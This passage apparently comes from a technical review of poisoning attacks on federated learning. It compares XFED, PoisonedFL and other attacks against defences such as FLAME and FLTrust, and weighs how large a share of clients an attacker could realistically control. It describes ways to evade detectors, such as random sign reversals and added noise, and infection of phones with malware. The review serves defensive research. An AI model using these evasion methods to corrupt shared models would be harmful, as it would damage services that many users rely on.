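| Mean | 81.43 | 29.42 | 17.70 | 85.22 |
| Median | 12.21 | 13.73 | 11.43 | 14.31 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.19 | 14.38 | 13.64 | 21.27 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.50 | 9.34 | 9.08 | 11.91 |
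| FLAME | 79.24 | 3.38 | 34.07 | – |

XFED does much more damage than Min-Max under FLAME, but the Fang attack does more damage than XFED under the median and the trimmed mean. The comparisons on another dataset, Fashion-MNIST, are less reliable because several results for Min-Max, Fang and A Little Is Enough are identical to two decimal places for two different neural networks, which would be very unlikely in separate runs.

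Mouri and colleagues' results don't support their explanation that XFED succeeds mainly because it sizes the malicious update to fall just inside the range a filter accepts. Both versions of XFED choose the size $\mu$ by the same rule, yet the model lost 79 points under FLAME with one version and 3 with the other. The size also only had to be roughly right. Replacing the multiplier of 4 with values from 3 to 7 changed the damage little, but under FLAME the damage fell to 34 points with a multiplier of 0 and to 2 points with a multiplier of 100.

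The formula suggests a better explanation, because $\phi$ in Mouri and colleagues' notation is the client's whole trained model, not its change during the round. Subtracting a multiple of $\phi$ shrinks the model without changing its direction, as long as $\mu$ is smaller than $\lVert\phi\rVert$. A filter that compares the angles between models cannot distinguish the shrunken model from the original. The version that uses only signs changes the angle, so FLAME can detect it.

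Pushing in the same direction every round probably helps XFED as well. All clients start a round from the same model, so their trained models point in nearly the same direction, and that direction changes little from one round to the next. Dishonest clients therefore keep pushing the same way without having to communicate. Mouri and colleagues did not measure how consistent the pushes were. XFED takes its direction from the trained model, so even consistent pushes would not make it evidence for random directions.

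### An independent test of PoisonedFL

Mouri and colleagues also tested PoisonedFL on MNIST and found a much weaker effect than Xie and colleagues had reported. Accuracy fell by 14 points under the trimmed mean and by 3.6 under FLAME, whereas the earlier results showed error rising by about 86 points under both. The new test lasted 275 rounds instead of 6,000, so the pushes had less time to add up. It also used 100 clients with IID data, a different network and a learning rate 100 times as high, so the number of rounds may not be the only reason for the weaker effect.

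A second test, on Purchase, was closer to the original conditions. It had 10,000 clients, and the server selected 1% of them in each of 500 rounds. The first four columns of results show the accuracy lost in this test, in percentage points, and the last shows the increase in error that Xie and colleagues reported. FLTrust is a defence in which the server trains on its own small, clean dataset and gives more weight to client updates that resemble the update it computes.

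| Defence | Min-Max | Fang | XFED | PoisonedFL | PoisonedFL, original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 41.93 | 40.22 | 44.70 | 43.22 | 53.77 |
| Trimmed mean | 44.21 | 23.56 | 60.97 | 62.22 | 45.51 |
| Multi-Krum | 42.47 | 32.88 | 40.22 | 41.37 | 62.50 |
| FLTrust | 5.88 | – | 2.86 | 3.60 | 45.82 |
| FLAME | 60.56 | – | 70.96 | 4.37 | 15.84 |

PoisonedFL again did a great deal of damage under the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, but its advantage over optimised attacks was much less consistent than in the original tests. It beat Min-Max by 18 points under the trimmed mean and roughly matched it under the median and Multi-Krum, but under FLAME, Min-Max did 56 points more damage. These results independently support the claim that a persistent random direction can defeat robust aggregation, but not that it generally beats optimisation.

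### Defences against persistent pushes

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that limiting an attacker's influence in each round is not enough, because attackers can coordinate their updates over time until training diverges. Their remedy combines a new clipping procedure with momentum, in which each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. If the average keeps 90% of its previous value each round, independent noise in honest updates shrinks to about 23% of its usual size, leaving less noise to mask an attacker's small, constant push.

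In a federation, momentum does not remove lasting differences between clients with different data, and a phone that takes part only once has no past gradients to average. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) describes how an attacker can get round the combined defence by using the momentum that the server broadcasts to redesign earlier attacks, including A Little Is Enough.

Keeping the same direction every round can help an attacker when the defence looks for inconsistent clients. With FLDetector on MNIST, the error rate stayed at its normal 4.72% under random noise, MPAF and the Fang attack, but rose to 90.02% under PoisonedFL. Xie and colleagues report that FLDetector classified all of PoisonedFL's fake clients as honest.

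They then designed three defences specifically against PoisonedFL. One counts how often the signs in each client's update reverse between consecutive rounds and removes the group of clients with fewer reversals. This worked on CIFAR-10 until the attacker began reversing about 8% of the signs at random each round and making those entries tiny. Detection then failed completely, and the attack still ruined the model. A server that compared updates many rounds apart might do better, because two updates that each had 8% of their signs reversed at random would still agree on about 85% of them.

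Another defence looks for clients that send nearly identical updates. The attacker can defeat it by adding separate random noise to the sizes in each fake client's update. Once the noise was about 1.2 times as long as the original vector of sizes, the server could no longer identify the fake clients, and the error rate stayed near 90%. The remaining defence shrinks the model's total movement to a fixed length. On Purchase with the median, the error rate fell but remained high because shrinking the movement does not change its direction.

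Studies disagree on how well FLTrust resists PoisonedFL. On MNIST, the attack raised the error rate to 88.65% in Xie and colleagues' tests, but reduced accuracy by only 7.2 points in tests by Mouri and colleagues, who recommend FLTrust for practical use. Both teams gave the server 100 clean examples for this task. FLTrust also depends on how evenly those examples are spread across classes. When Mouri and colleagues increased the share from a single class from 10% to 90% on Purchase, accuracy without an attack fell from 73.9% to 60.2%, and the accuracy loss caused by XFED rose from 8.8 to 17.1 points.

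## How the share of compromised clients limits both kinds of attack

Most of the reported gaps between learned and random attacks come from experiments in which the attacker controlled 10% to 50% of the clients. In a federation of phones, the attacker may control one client in a thousand or fewer, and the server picks only some clients for each round. Most rounds then include no compromised client, so even a much better attack may add very little damage.

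### How often the attacker gets into a round

If a share $p$ of a large population is compromised and the server picks $n$ clients at random, the chance that a round includes at least one compromised client is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The table applies this to rounds of 50 clients and a training run of 500 rounds.

| Share compromised | Chance that a round includes a compromised client | Average number in a round | Rounds affected out of 500 |
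|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.005 | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.05 | 24 |
| 1% | 39.5% | 0.5 | 197 |
| 20% | Nearly 100% | 10 | 500 |

Larger rounds are more likely to include a compromised client, but each compromised client makes up a smaller part of the round. With 5,000 clients per round and 0.1% of clients compromised, 99% of rounds include at least one compromised client, but the average round has only five. With 1% of clients compromised, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that round size had no noticeable effect on the damage, except for model poisoning under the plain mean.

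Under the trimmed mean, the directed attack described earlier shifts each parameter by about 0.42 standard deviations per round when a fifth of the clients are dishonest. The shift is about 0.05 standard deviations when one of 50 clients is dishonest and one value is trimmed at each end. If 0.1% of all clients are dishonest, one is among the 50 in about one round in 20, so the average shift per round is about 180 times smaller than at 20%. At 0.01%, it is about 1,800 times smaller.

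A random attacker who sends one outlying value causes a shift as large as the learned attack does, but the shift is as likely to help the model as to harm it. The learned attack may therefore do many times as much damage as the random one, even when few clients are compromised. But as the share of compromised clients falls, so does the difference between the damage the two attacks add, which is what a user of the model would notice.

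Honest clients also have more time to repair the model between attacks. In the earlier example, they remove 1% of the displacement each round. A fixed push of length $\delta$ that arrives in only 4.9% of rounds then displaces the model by about $5\delta$ on average, instead of $100\delta$.

Some techniques used in learned attacks also stop working when the share of compromised clients is low. An attacker with only one client in a round gains nothing from coordinating updates and cannot surround a crafted update with near copies to get it past Krum. PoisonedFL, which pushes in one random direction throughout training, sets the size of its updates from the difference between two consecutive models. But at a share of 0.1%, the attacker has only about a 0.24% chance of having a client in both of two given consecutive rounds. XFED has a similar problem because each device estimates the size of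 its update from the models it has received itself, and a phone that takes part only once has no earlier models to use.

### What share an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker controls at most 0.1% of the clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Earlier work on untargeted attacks usually assumed 20% to 50%, in federations of 50 to 100 clients that all took part in every round. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones.

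The limit for model poisoning is lower because the attacker has to break into each device, avoid anti-malware checks and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone with this much access could make money more directly, such as by stealing login details or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might compromise a double-digit percentage of clients, but could probably tamper with the server too.

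They base their limits on surveys and discussions among experts, not on records of attacks. A fixed percentage is also a poor measure of difficulty, because the attacker's costs depend on the number of devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues price a phone at about $25, so buying enough phones would cost the following:

| Clients in the federation | Phones for a 0.1% share | Cost | Phones for a 20% share | Cost |
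|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | $25 | 200 | $5,000 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | $25,000 | 200,000 | $5 million |
| 1 billion | 1 million | $25 million | 200 million | $5 billion |

These costs exclude the work of modifying and running the phones, but the price of the hardware would not stop someone from controlling 20% of a federation of a thousand phones. The limits are most convincing for services with many millions of users.

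Chen and colleagues consider shares of 1% to 10% practical, which is 10 to 1,000 times the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose. Their server picks 10 of 100 clients at random, so a single compromised client takes part in a tenth of the rounds and supplies a tenth of the updates in those rounds. This gives the attacker much more influence than one compromised client among 50 every 20 rounds. Their published results cover only backdoor attacks, so they do not show how well untargeted attacks work at these shares.

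Other recent papers still test larger shares. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tests an attack with 5% to 20% of clients compromised, usually in a federation of 50. *FIDELIS* (2025) tests a defence in federations of 50 to 150 clients, with 5% to 45% compromised. Such tests can show whether a defence works under severe conditions, but they are of little use for estimating the damage to expect in a large service.

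### Damage at low shares under the plain mean

Shejwalkar and colleagues used three datasets to measure untargeted attacks within their proposed limits. They split FEMNIST's 3,400 writers into 34,000 clients to make the federation larger and the data more uneven. The data poisoners used the tuned label flipping described earlier, and the model poisoners sent enormous updates. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost under the plain mean, as given in the paper's introduction.

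| Dataset | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 0.1 | 9.0 |

The paper gives conflicting FEMNIST figures for both kinds of attack. For data poisoning, the figures are 2 and about 5 points. For model poisoning, the results section gives a loss of about 2 points, but the figure elsewhere is 10. None of the paper's tables shows which figures are right.

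Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning with a plain mean is highly robust in practice. The losses from data poisoning are small enough to support that conclusion, but losses of 9 or 10 points from model poisoning would matter to most providers.

Their measure also understates the damage. They define an attack's impact as the highest accuracy in any round without the attack, minus the highest accuracy in any round with it. If an attack wrecks the model in round 300, the calculation still uses the highest accuracy from the first 299 rounds.

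A single huge update is enough to wreck the model under the plain mean. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest multiplying the malicious update by a number as large as $10^{20}$. The server makes 25,000 selections during training on FEMNIST, so at a share of 0.01% it picks a compromised client 2.5 times on average. It has only about an 8% chance of never picking one. In the other 92% of runs, the final model would probably be useless, even though an earlier one was accurate. A server that tests the model after every round could go back to the earlier version, but one that just deploys the final model could not rely on that earlier accuracy.

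The measurements are therefore consistent with the proof by Blanchard and colleagues that one dishonest client can control a plain mean. The proof applies to rounds that include such a client, and those rounds are rare when the share of compromised clients is low.

In the two smaller federations, a compromised share of 0.01% equals half a client on Purchase and a tenth of a client on CIFAR-10, so these runs cannot have used a fixed set of compromised clients. They can approximate how often a client from a much larger population would appear, but not how much data it would hold.

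Optimisation hardly matters for model poisoning in these tests. Shejwalkar and colleagues plot a single line for all the model-poisoning attacks when the server takes a plain mean of the updates, because each attack simply sends an arbitrarily large update. Random noise of the same size would do as much damage. The damage depends mostly on how early the server picks a compromised client.

Nobody has compared optimised and random training samples at these shares, but earlier results allow a rough estimate. In the test by Fang and colleagues, optimised images with 3.3% of the total influence added about 5 percentage points of error under the plain mean. If 0.1% of clients each had a sixth of their data poisoned, the poison's influence would be about 0.017%. If damage is proportional to influence, the poison would add about 0.025 percentage points of error, far too little to distinguish from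 chance.

A small share of compromised clients limits the damage somewhat differently in Sun and colleagues' study, because each client keeps its own model. An attacker who poisoned one client in a thousand could still severely damage that client's model. Most other clients would be barely affected, since poisoning had little effect on clients that were not attacked directly, except on the Landmine dataset.

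### Damage at low shares under robust rules

Shejwalkar and colleagues also designed a stronger learned attack for servers that use robust aggregation. The attacker first runs reversed training on the compromised clients' clean data, then scales the resulting update to the average length of honest updates and searches for the multiple that moves the server's result furthest. Against Multi-Krum, the attacker instead searches for the largest multiple at which the rule still selects the poisoned updates.

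Under norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, none of the attacks they tested, including this one, lowered accuracy by more than about one point within their realistic limits. The drop stayed below one point in most settings even when 1% of clients were compromised.

The tests did not include a random baseline, but even if random corruption did no damage, a learned attack's advantage in these results would be at most about one point. Detecting a smaller gap would take many runs. For example, if accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, it would take about 32 runs of each attack for a half-point gap to equal two standard errors of the difference.

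Slow poisoning might still add up over a longer run. To test this, Shejwalkar and colleagues continued training for 5,000 rounds with model poisoners making up 0.1% of clients, ten times their limit. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, while norm bounding lost less than 5 points. But the attacks chose a new update each round, so a persistent attack like PoisonedFL could still do more damage.

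Many federations may not have this protection. Of the nine industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed, only IBM's and Alibaba's list robust aggregation rules such as Krum. Seven of the nine support differential privacy, which often limits the length of updates or gradients. Such a limit would stop an enormous update only if the server enforced it, because a model poisoner can ignore any limit that the client's own software applies.

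Norm bounding would add little computation. The server measures the length of each update once, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, about 12.5 million comparisons in a round of 5,000 clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that norm bounding protected the model about as well as rules that need more computation, at realistic shares of compromised clients. On FEMNIST with 10% of clients compromised, it did better than the trimmed mean.

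### Limiting how much data each client can use

The data-poisoning losses above come from compromised clients with far more data than an ordinary phone would hold. Each one trained on 20,000 flipped examples for FEMNIST and Purchase and 50,000 for CIFAR-10. For FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, this is about 1,000 times the average client's dataset. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that 100 times is a realistic maximum, because a phone can process only a limited amount of data before the round ends.

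The paper reports that damage rose slightly as compromised clients' datasets grew from the average size to 10,000 times that size. It describes the effect on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 as negligible up to 1,000 times the average, even with 1% of clients compromised and a plain mean. This is hard to reconcile with the losses of 1.5 to 5 points it reports with 0.1% of clients compromised, which also came from datasets about 1,000 times the average. The recommendation to cap each client's dataset is sensible, but the paper is inconsistent about how much accuracy a cap would preserve.

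A cap matters more when the server weights clients by their number of examples, as standard federated averaging does. In a round of 50 clients, one with 100 times the average amount of data would have 100/149, or 67%, of the total weight if the other 49 each had the average amount. To prevent this, the server would need a much lower cap or equal weights.

The training software on each device has to enforce any cap on dataset size, since the server cannot see the data. This works against a data poisoner, who does not control the software, but not against a model poisoner, who does. A cap would also do little against optimised samples. Sun and colleagues injected samples equal to only 20% of each client's existing data, and their learned attack still did far more damage than random samples. A cap therefore weakens attacks that rely on large amounts of flipped data, and could make optimisation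 more worthwhile.

### Federations of organisations

When the clients are organisations, all of them usually take part in every round, so random selection gives no protection. Shejwalkar and colleagues modelled 50 organisations that each collect data from many users, some of whom submit poisoned examples. They still found data poisoning completely ineffective, even when the server took a plain mean of the updates.

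The likely reason is that the malicious users' influence is diluted. If 0.1% of users are malicious and spread evenly, about 0.1% of each organisation's data is poisoned. If they are all customers of the same organisation, they make up 5% of its users, but it supplies only one of the 50 updates. An organisation can also inspect its data and remove anyone who contributes a suspicious amount.

In a federation of five hospitals, a single dishonest hospital makes up 20% of the clients and can attack in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in such federations, because organisations sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and risk prosecution. These conditions may make an attack less likely, but they do not reduce the damage if one happens. Results measured with 20% of clients compromised therefore apply most directly to small federations of organisations.

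### Could fake clients make the share large?

Xie and colleagues accept that an attacker can't afford to compromise a large share of genuine phones, but argue that the attacker can register fake clients instead, using software that imitates Android phones and can run on a laptop. In their experiments, a sixth of all clients are fake.

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a provider already protects its service against fake accounts. They say that if an attacker can run millions of them, the provider should fix its identity checks before deploying federated learning. They cite a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019. That figure shows that a provider can remove fake accounts on a huge scale, but also that attackers can create that many.

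The size of the federation also matters. To control 20% of all clients, an attacker needs to add 250 fake clients to 1,000 genuine ones, or 250 million to a billion. The 250 could go unnoticed in a small federation with open registration, but a large provider that checks whether each device is genuine would probably notice 250 million.

Mouri and colleagues agree that identity checks are a serious obstacle for fake clients and propose malware on genuine phones instead. They describe a hypothetical attack on Gboard in which the malware spreads through malicious apps or software updates, waits until the phone takes part in training, and then alters its update. The infected phones never communicate, so the attacker avoids the cost and risk of running a command server. But the attacker still has to infect the phones, and Mouri and colleagues' main tests assume that 20% of clients are compromised,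 which would be 200,000 phones in a federation of a million.

Those who think such a campaign is possible point to real malware such as Joker, which steals data through malicious apps. Such malware shows that attackers can infect devices and stay hidden, but not that anyone has poisoned a federated model this way. Both sides argue from what an attack would cost and what checks could catch, so evidence from actual incidents could change their conclusions considerably.

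How an attacker gains a large share of clients also affects which attack is practical. Fake clients are the easiest way, but they give the attacker little information for optimising an attack, so they suit a persistent random attack like PoisonedFL. Infected phones hold genuine data from which an attacker can estimate honest updates, but each additional one is harder to obtain, so attackers with the best information for a learned attack are likely to control fewer clients.
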